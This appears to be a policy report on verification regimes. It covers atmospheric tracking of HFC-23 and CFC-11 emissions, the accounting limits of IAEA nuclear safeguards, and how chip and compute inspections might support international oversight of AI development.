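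Other countries have much smaller discrepancies. South Korea emitted about 230 tonnes and reported less than 10. Seven countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes but listed about 20 in their latest reports to the UN climate convention. Australia reported more than the measurements suggest it emitted.

Together, the regional estimates cover only 43 ± 10 per cent of global emissions, which leaves about 8,000 tonnes unlocated. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent regional estimates, but they accounted for only 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories reported generating, or about 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, most of the unlocated emissions would still be unexplained. The rest could come from parts of China that Gosan's measurements don't cover, from factories that generate more than they report, or from an unknown source.

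#### How an honest report can be wrong

TEAP gives an example of how a factory could report zero emissions without lying. Suppose the operator tests the main vent four times a year, and each time the HFC-23 happens to be going to the incinerator. The operator finds none and reports zero, although gas escapes on other days or through other outlets. An operator may also record zero when the amount is too small for the instrument to detect.

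India reported zero emissions from its five factories for 2023. TEAP could not fully explain why emissions per factory varied so much between countries, and wrote that only inspections by the operators or national authorities could settle such details. China introduced a standard method for calculating and reporting these emissions in March 2026. Some factories already undergo independent verification because the Multilateral Fund requires it for projects it pays for.

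The legal obligation is vague too. Parties to the Kigali Amendment must destroy HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable". In its own projects, the Fund takes this to mean releasing no more HFC-23 than 0.1 per cent of the HCFC-22 produced. In 2023 that limit would have been about 1,200 tonnes worldwide, close to what governments reported. Emissions estimated from the air samples were equivalent to 1.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, though some of this HFC-23 comes from other sources.

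The mismatch was one of the more contentious subjects at the 2025 Meeting of the Parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). According to the Ozone Secretariat, the November 2026 decision relies on voluntary data and further analysis and does not require anyone to explain the gap. Another year of analysis may rule out some explanations, but the missing information is probably in factory records and pipes, which the panel has no right to inspect.

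### CFC-11

An earlier discrepancy, in emissions of CFC-11, had a better outcome. CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam, because it evaporates as the foam sets, leaving tiny bubbles that insulate well. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the worldwide phase-out took full effect in 2010. Old foams and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, but emissions should have kept falling as this stock, which scientists call the "bank", ran down.

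In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, by Stephen Montzka and others in *Nature*, showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen. The gas's concentration was still falling, but only about half as fast since 2012 as before. The simplest calculation gave an increase in emissions of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent.

The scientists had to consider whether a change in atmospheric mixing explained the apparent increase in emissions. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if less stratospheric air mixes downwards, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even when emissions stay the same. Their more detailed models suggested that this might account for up to half of the increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by about half, which pointed to a new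 source in the north. Old foam was unlikely to have started leaking so much faster, so they concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

#### Finding the source

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had used CFC-11 in foam. Some told investigators it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

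In May 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Using measurements from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma, they found that eastern China emitted 7 ± 3 thousand tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

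It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The scientists found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but they had no suitable measurements for much of the world, so nobody knows where the rest came from. The stations also could not identify individual factories, so campaigners and Chinese inspectors had to do that on the ground.

#### Enforcement and the fall in emissions

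In 2018 China's environment ministry sent inspectors to more than 1,000 foam companies. It reported finding CFC-11 at about ten of them, and the authorities also shut down illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to prison for using the chemical. The government also tightened supervision of factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

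The amounts that inspectors publicly reported seizing were tiny compared with the thousands of tonnes of emissions detected in the atmosphere each year. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or the producers stopped before anyone reached them.

In any case, emissions fell quickly. Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021, one by Montzka and others and one by Park and others, gave these figures:

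| Region | CFC-11 emissions in 2019 (thousand tonnes) | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| World | 52 ± 10 | 18 ± 6 since 2018 |
| Eastern China | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 10 ± 3 since 2014–2017 |

Global CFC-11 emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 average. The total is more uncertain than the change because the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 is not known exactly. The atmosphere holds about five million tonnes of the gas and loses about a fiftieth of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. A 10 per cent error in the lifetime would shift the emissions estimate for a given year by about 10,000 tonnes, but the estimates for 2018 and 2019 would shift by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them would hardly change.

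It is less clear how much of the fall the discovery and inspections caused. Factories that make CFC-11 usually also release some carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Emissions of these two gases from eastern China had also been higher than expected, and they dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the first paper came out. Park and colleagues still thought that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and the government might have prevented a substantial delay in ozone recovery.

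Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside walls and refrigerators. The 2021 estimate put the amount that unreported production had added to this bank at between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. Air samples provide little information about gas that has not yet escaped. In a briefing to governments that July, EIA (2021) still listed the size of the bank and the exact scale of the unexpected emissions as unknown.

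Making CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so the Chinese authorities had a clear task in that case. Factories may legally generate HFC-23, but an inspector has to judge whether they destroy enough of it. Violations are therefore probably harder to find, even in a factory whose emissions are well known.

### Chemicals exempted as feedstock

Some emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals are legal. The Protocol's limits don't apply to feedstock, the chemicals that factories turn into other products. For example, a company may make unlimited amounts of carbon tetrachloride to convert into a refrigerant. Governments have to report how much feedstock their countries produce and use, but they don't have to reduce it.

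The exemption seemed harmless when the Parties considered it in the 1990s. TEAP estimated that well-run factories lost about 0.5 per cent of their feedstock to the air and expected the losses to decrease. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and the usual loss is now estimated at 3.6 per cent: 2.5 per cent during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent when factories convert the chemical into the final product.

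Factories made about 990,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 for feedstock in 2024. At the old rate, about 5,000 tonnes of it would have escaped. TEAP now uses the higher rate too, and estimates that about 35,000 tonnes escaped.

Air measurements showed that carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, far more than a 0.5 per cent loss and the other known sources could explain. Researchers revised the estimated loss for this chemical to 4.3 per cent. For other feedstocks, they compared emissions calculated from air samples with reported production and got 2 to 4 per cent. A separate estimate then added up the losses at each stage and produced the 3.6 per cent figure. The two methods agree, which makes the new rate fairly convincing as an average, though individual chemicals may differ. Some work has suggested a loss of 26 per cent for halon-1301, but Reimann and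 colleagues consider that figure insufficiently supported.

They then projected when the chlorine and bromine that threaten ozone over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level, a common benchmark for recovery:

| Feedstock losses from 2024 | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Stay at current rates | 2073 (range 2072–2077) |
| Fall to 0.5 per cent | 2066 |
| Fall to zero | 2065 |

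The delay is therefore about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Reducing losses to 0.5 per cent would achieve nearly as much as eliminating them. If factories can meet that old standard, governments could avoid most of the delay without banning feedstock use.

The projection depends on how much feedstock industry will need. Reimann and colleagues assume that carbon tetrachloride production will grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then level off. Much of the growth comes from making hydrofluoroolefins, refrigerants that are replacing HFCs because they warm the climate less. Use of HCFC-142b is also growing, because factories turn it into a plastic for electric car batteries. So making a product that helps the climate may harm the ozone layer unless the factory prevents leaks. The leaks also warm the climate, and by mid-century they could be equivalent to about 300 million tonnes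 of carbon dioxide a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

Leaks from old equipment, as well as feedstock emissions, are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a separate study, which found that the projected recovery date had slipped by 17 years since 2006. Scientists can't distinguish these sources from an air sample alone, because a molecule of CFC-11 from a 1980s refrigerator is identical to one from an illegal factory. They also need production records, estimates of the bank or measurements of related gases.

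### Regions without stations

The global calculation can reveal unreported emissions from almost anywhere, but most of the world has no station that could locate the source. Gosan was well placed to observe eastern China. If the illegal CFC-11 had come from a region with no station downwind, scientists would still have seen the global increase but might not have been able to identify the country it came from.

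EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* notes that governments have discussed filling these gaps for several years. The Ozone Secretariat has assessed possible sites and refined its estimates of what new stations would cost. In Kigali in November 2026, delegates discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but they could not agree on matters such as how potential host countries would operate them, and they adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on measures to improve import and export licensing, data reporting and the fight against illegal trade, and will return to these in 2027.

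The issues included money, control of the data, and liability. Data control and liability may be especially sensitive for a host government, because a station could reveal unreported emissions from its own factories or a neighbour's. Scientists can publish such a finding, as they did for eastern China, but they cannot require a government to inspect a factory, and only the Parties can decide whether one of them has broken the treaty.

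Existing measurements are also at risk. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). A closed station is hard to replace because a new one would lack its past readings, and scientists detected the CFC-11 emissions by comparing new readings with a steady decline over the previous decade.

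## How nuclear inspectors count material

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air once they escape, but plutonium in a sealed container leaves no trace there. IAEA inspectors therefore have to visit the places where a state keeps its nuclear material and check that none is missing.

Governments negotiated a model for the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires, and the agency published it in 1971 as INFCIRC/153. The model gives inspectors the task of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors need to show only that a state has removed material and cannot explain where it went, not that anyone is building a bomb. The model also relies on deterrence, since a government that expects early detection may not try to divert material.

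### Putting numbers on the promise

INFCIRC/153 does not define "significant" or "timely". According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, was responsible for defining them. In 1977 the Group proposed values for the amount of material that matters, the time inspectors have to notice a loss, the probability that they notice it, and the rate of false alarms. The IAEA accepted these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

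A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. It allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake it for the minimum needed to make a bomb.

The amount depends on the material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share to about 4 per cent for most power reactors. At 20 per cent or more, the IAEA calls the uranium highly enriched and treats it as directly usable in weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it chemically. The values in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, with the standard detection goals that Cochran lists, are:

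| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

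The times in the third column assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. Cochran finds the estimate for metal reasonable, because in 1945 Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he notes that a state could make the parts in less time than the one-month goal, and that a month is too short for diplomacy to stop it from doing so. Tight budgets and reluctant governments keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

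The 20 per cent line also has the odd effect that enriching uranium can increase the number of significant quantities a state holds. A state with 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent has one significant quantity. If it enriched this uranium further, it would get about 80 kg of weapons-grade material, which counts as three.

### The Standing Advisory Group

The IAEA's Director General set up the Group in 1975 with ten members. It now has up to 20, according to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director General chooses among them for renewable three-year terms. Members serve as individuals, but each needs their government's consent, and most come from their country's safeguards authority.

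The Group may advise on technical goals, on how to inspect more effectively with the money available, and on new kinds of verification involving nuclear material, but it makes no decisions. Its terms of reference also include checking whether the goals remain valid in changing "technical, legal and political circumstances", so its advice is not purely technical. John Carlson, an Australian official who chaired the Group from 2001 to 2006, values it in *SAGSI* partly as a "reality check" on what member states will accept.

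The Group's reports go only to the Director General and the IAEA's staff, whereas the ozone technology panel's reports are public. Even the Board of Governors does not see the Group's reports, and since 1989 it has not received regular outlines of the Group's work. Carlson regrets the lack of openness but suspects it may be for the best, because the Board has become more political. Secrecy may protect the experts from pressure, but it also makes it hard for a government without a national in the Group to tell why the agency chose a particular number.

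### The material balance

Inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a warehouse. The operator divides a site into areas, records everything that enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes stock. The stock list gives the type, amount, form and location of the material, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The balance for each area is:

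material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the operator finds only 530 kg, 20 kg is unaccounted for, which is two and a half significant quantities.

At an ordinary power reactor, the difference between the material recorded and the material found should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the difference is almost never zero. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and plutonium powder sticks to the inside of pipes and filters. Some plants even measure more material than their records show.

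Inspectors make their own measurements to check the operator's. They weigh containers, measure their radiation from outside, and send small samples to a laboratory. A state that wanted to cheat could exaggerate how much material it had discarded as waste, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. It could also, without falsifying its records, take so little that the loss looked like measurement error.

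### How much could disappear

This last method has a serious problem at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure its yearly balance to within 1 per cent of that amount, the standard error is 80 kg. Even when no plutonium is missing, the measured balance will typically differ from zero by roughly that much.

The Standing Advisory Group recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard errors:

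alarm level = 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg

If the state really has removed some plutonium, chance errors may still push the measured shortfall above or below the true loss. For the shortfall to exceed 132 kg in 95 cases out of 100, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

detectable loss = 132 kg + 132 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If the state took one, or 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if it had taken nothing. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold until they had a 95 per cent chance of catching an 8 kg loss, but the alarm would then go off in about 94 per cent of the years when nothing was missing. To meet both targets, the plant would have to measure its balance to within about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of its yearly throughput.

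*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a similar calculation from 1990 by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who got 246 kg for the large Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA knew about the problem. For some time it used a looser standard, based on what accountants could detect at a given plant, and later dropped the term from its rules. Lyman suspects this helped hide how poor the method was.

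### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant each time. With the same 1 per cent error, the plant in the example would give:

| Balance every | Plutonium handled (kg) | Standard error (kg) | Detectable loss (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 | 80 | 263 |
| Month | 667 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Week | 154 | 1.5 | 5 |

A weekly balance could therefore catch someone who took 8 kg at once, as Miller also found. However, the table leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each period, and shortening the period does not reduce that error. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, 52 balances a year would also produce two or three false alarms. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, add that stopping and cleaning out a large plant to take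 stock takes about a week. Operators instead have to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant is running, which is less accurate.

Frequent balances are also less useful against slow diversion. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would need to take only about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. The yearly standard error would then be about 11 kg, and the detectable loss about 36 kg. But if an instrument reads 1 per cent too high every week, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the yearly error is 80 kg again.

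Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance. A seal on a tank of plutonium solution shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. Cameras can record the pond where used fuel waits and the route to the machine that chops it up. These measures leave fewer ways to remove material unnoticed, though they don't make the material balance more accurate. Kuperman and colleagues think they cannot replace better accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover.

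#### Two plants

Discrepancies can take years to resolve. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. The operator said it was stuck in the equipment, but could measure it there only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. So even if the explanation was right, inspectors could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and recover the material. The operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

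At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant under European safeguards, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, which stayed inside the plant. Nobody confirmed the leak for nine months, although the company had told a conference in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. Lyman gives the accountants some credit for noticing a discrepancy before the safety staff noticed anything. But they took eight months to detect a loss of nearly 24 significant quantities, when the goal is to detect a loss of one within a month.

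### Is 8 kilograms too much?

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, calculated that the same design with 3 kg would explode with the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. A skilled designer could get the same yield from 1 kg. Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its values to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

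The IAEA had traced its numbers to a 1967 UN document and treated smaller bombs as special cases that needed the highly sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states. Cochran and Paine replied that the United States had tested such devices in 1951 and that much of the design knowledge had since become public. They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a bomb-maker can recover much of what is lost. They thought the limit should be well below one bomb's worth in any case, because a state could take a little from each of several plants.

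In September 1994 the IAEA's head of safeguards answered in a letter that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, taking into account the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them. The official added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a loss of any size, so a state that takes less than 8 kg still risks detection.

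The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that member states "set the benchmarks". They preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The IAEA was then spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought lower figures could easily double that.

Outside experts disagreed about the right number. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could manage with less material and called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". An executive at a fuel-reprocessing company said the real aim was to shut down her industry.

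Cochran and Paine were right about the physics, at least for states with capable engineers. But lowering the significant quantity to 1 kg would not have made instruments more accurate. In the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the detectable loss would still be 263 kg, which would count as 263 significant quantities. The change would have mattered more in places with small stocks, where inspectors would have had to come more often, and in disputes such as the one at Tokai, where they could have demanded a clean-out years earlier.

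The value is still 8 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg internally, according to Moore, who estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change is a political matter. Historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues more broadly that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology came out of political, legal and technical bargaining, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. The 8 kg figure fits this description well, since it began as an expert estimate and governments have kept it largely because a better one would cost more.

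### What Iraq had not declared

Even a perfect material balance covers only the material a state has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared reactor fuel was in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, the site where inspectors had been checking the fuel.

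Inspectors had until then mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, but now they also had to check whether it was complete. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994), from four American laboratories, described the new aim as assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. The Standing Advisory Group recommended ways to provide this assurance, and in 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. The programme divided the measures into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal powers.

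#### Wiping the walls

Environmental sampling belonged to the first group. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the dust. Enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium that are almost impossible to clean up completely, and the proportion of uranium-235 in a particle shows how far someone has enriched it. If inspectors find particles at 60 per cent in a plant that is supposed to stop at 4 per cent, the operator has to explain them. The IAEA has used the method routinely since 1995. Cochran quotes Miller's view that it dramatically improved the chance of catching a declared plant making bomb-grade uranium.

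Dust sampling works less well in two other cases. An operator could secretly make extra uranium at the declared enrichment, and the dust would look normal. A hidden plant is also hard to detect because inspectors have to know where to take samples. Miller estimated that a hidden centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year might cover only 500 square metres, about two tennis courts, and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Such a plant works under vacuum, so leaks draw air in and release very little uranium.

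#### The Additional Protocol

The second group of measures led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-related research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. For buildings on a nuclear site that they are already inspecting, the notice can be as short as two hours.

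With this information, the IAEA can assess the state as a whole. Analysts list the plausible routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of bomb material. For example, it might remove used fuel from a declared reactor, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then concentrate on the most important steps in these routes. Analysts consider what the state could do, not what it intends. Carlson sees this approach as an improvement on the old uniform rules, under which the states with the largest nuclear industries got the most inspections whether or not they posed the greatest risk.

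If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity in a state with an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect that state's declared plants less often and allow itself more time to detect a loss. The IAEA first drew a broader conclusion in 1999.

Kuperman and colleagues worry about this trade because fewer checks on declared plutonium are safe only if the IAEA can find every secret plant that might process it, and if the state cannot send the plutonium abroad. Lyman reports that the agency's own safeguards director conceded that the Additional Protocol does not guarantee finding every hidden site. Carlson also accepts that nobody can confirm that something is absent as firmly as they can confirm a stock of plutonium, and that the broader conclusion depends on expert judgement. The Protocol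 is still a large gain, because no improvement in accounting would have exposed Iraq's secret buildings. But it is doubtful that this gain justifies fewer inspections at plants where the accounting was already weak.

### States without the Protocol

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2025, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 138 of them also had the Protocol in force, according to IAEA figures reported by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 and was still evaluating the other 63. For the 44 states without the Protocol, the agency can at best conclude that the material they declared remained in peaceful use.

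Many of the 44 have little or no nuclear industry. Others have refused for political reasons. Egypt has long argued that it should not accept more duties while Israel stays outside the NPT, and Brazil has objected to new obligations while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Brazil also guards its enrichment technology. In 2004 inspectors found much of the equipment at its Resende plant behind walls and covers, though the two sides agreed on access later that year.

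Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It stopped in February 2021 in response to the US withdrawal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Inspectors lost much of their access to information about activities outside declared sites, which made the later dispute over Iran's compliance harder to settle.

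Saudi Arabia may set a precedent for new nuclear programmes. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that does not require it to adopt the Protocol, as Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that the powers Saudi Arabia was preparing to grant the agency came close to the Protocol, and in November he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", according to Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA ATÔMICA APROVA ACORDO NUCLEAR ENTRE ESTADOS UNIDOS E ARÁBIA SAUDITA*. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes it harder to hide something at a known plant, but it would not help inspectors find an undeclared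 one, which was the problem in Iraq.

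## Inspecting AI development on the nuclear pattern

In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international institution for AI that could set standards, help verify them, and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal, which also calls for mandatory testing of frontier models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

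Inspectors for such an institution would need to count the specialised chips that AI runs on, the computation those chips perform, or the finished models. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

### How the IAEA's tools would translate

Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for a counterpart to each in AI. The tools fall into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news stories and tips from other governments. The IAEA compares the streams, so a false report in one may conflict with evidence in another. Krawec rated each tool on how complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start, and discusses three examples in detail:

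| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources (news, papers, social media) | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes | Developers publish their compute use, incidents and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

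The ratings depend mostly on who has to agree. A few researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking them. Listing the hardware in a data centre is not technically hard, but no international body has the power to demand the list. Unfortunately, nuclear inspectors base their accounts on the inventory and treat the database, the most feasible tool, as supplementary.

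None of these three examples requires an inspector to enter a building. The IAEA's other main tools might translate roughly as follows:

- **Design information.** States give the IAEA the plans of a nuclear plant, and inspectors check that the building matches them. The plans of a data centre would show its power supply, cooling and the links between chips. Large training runs need very fast links, so the plans would help to show what the site could do.
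- **Material accounting.** Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so the balance should come out exactly, as it does for the fuel assemblies at a power reactor.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors could check serial numbers and compare computer logs with the developer's declaration.
- **Environmental sampling.** This has no real counterpart, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no telltale dust.
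- **Whole-state assessment.** Analysts could combine chip imports, electricity use and research output to judge whether a country might have a large undeclared project.

Counting chips is therefore easier than weighing plutonium, but it doesn't show what the chips computed. Inspectors would need a second account, for computation, and its errors could be large. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. If the logs cover 95 per cent of that, 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations are unaccounted for, which is more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for a whole training run. In practice the gap would probably be much larger than 5 per cent, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

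Capabilities are even harder to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, whereas someone checking what an AI system can do may need to be as capable as the system. This is a good reason to start by inspecting hardware, but hardware inspections alone cannot determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

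### Chips as the controlled material

The case for treating chips like uranium is partly that a few companies dominate the supply chain, with Nvidia leading in chip design and TSMC and ASML in manufacturing. The chips can also be counted, and developers train the largest models at sites that use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide.

The last advantage is larger than it may seem, because a large computing cluster draws far more power than a small centrifuge plant. Marvin Miller's hypothetical hidden plant would need less than 100 kilowatts to make a bomb's worth of uranium a year. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100 kilowatts would run about 70 chips. Even at full speed, these would need over four years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do it in little more than a day, but would draw about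 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, which narrows the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

A small building full of chips is still hard to find. Hatz notes that even leading advocates of controlling compute accept that the comparison with uranium has limits, because chips are not radioactive and a developer can release a model's weights, which has no nuclear parallel. A country could also get a forbidden model by stealing its weights, without buying the chips used to train it.

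AI chips already get past export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, however, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips.

The supply chain is also widening. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The column, by a former congressman, blames American export controls for encouraging Chinese suppliers. It compares the controls with a 1998 law that treated commercial satellites as weapons, which led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. The column opposes new chip controls,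 and export controls are only one of the reasons China wants its own industry, but the shipments make it hard to claim that only a few allied countries can supply advanced chips.

This is a more serious problem for export controls than for a treaty. Controls work only while the excluded country lacks a supplier, but a treaty that included China could cover Huawei's factories as well as TSMC's. A handful of manufacturers is still few enough to inspect. In the nuclear regime, states control exports, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while the IAEA carries out inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that an AI agency would likewise depend on governments to restrict the trade in chips.

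### What inspectors could check today

| Check | State in late 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Required in the EU above 10²⁵ operations | Record what the developer declares |
| Timing a chip's replies | Demonstrated | Show roughly where the chip is |
| Inventory of a data centre | Technically simple, but no international body collects it | Show how many chips a site holds |
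| Checking snapshots of a model in training | Research | Test whether the declared run took place |
| Limits built into chips | Research | Stop a run that is too large |

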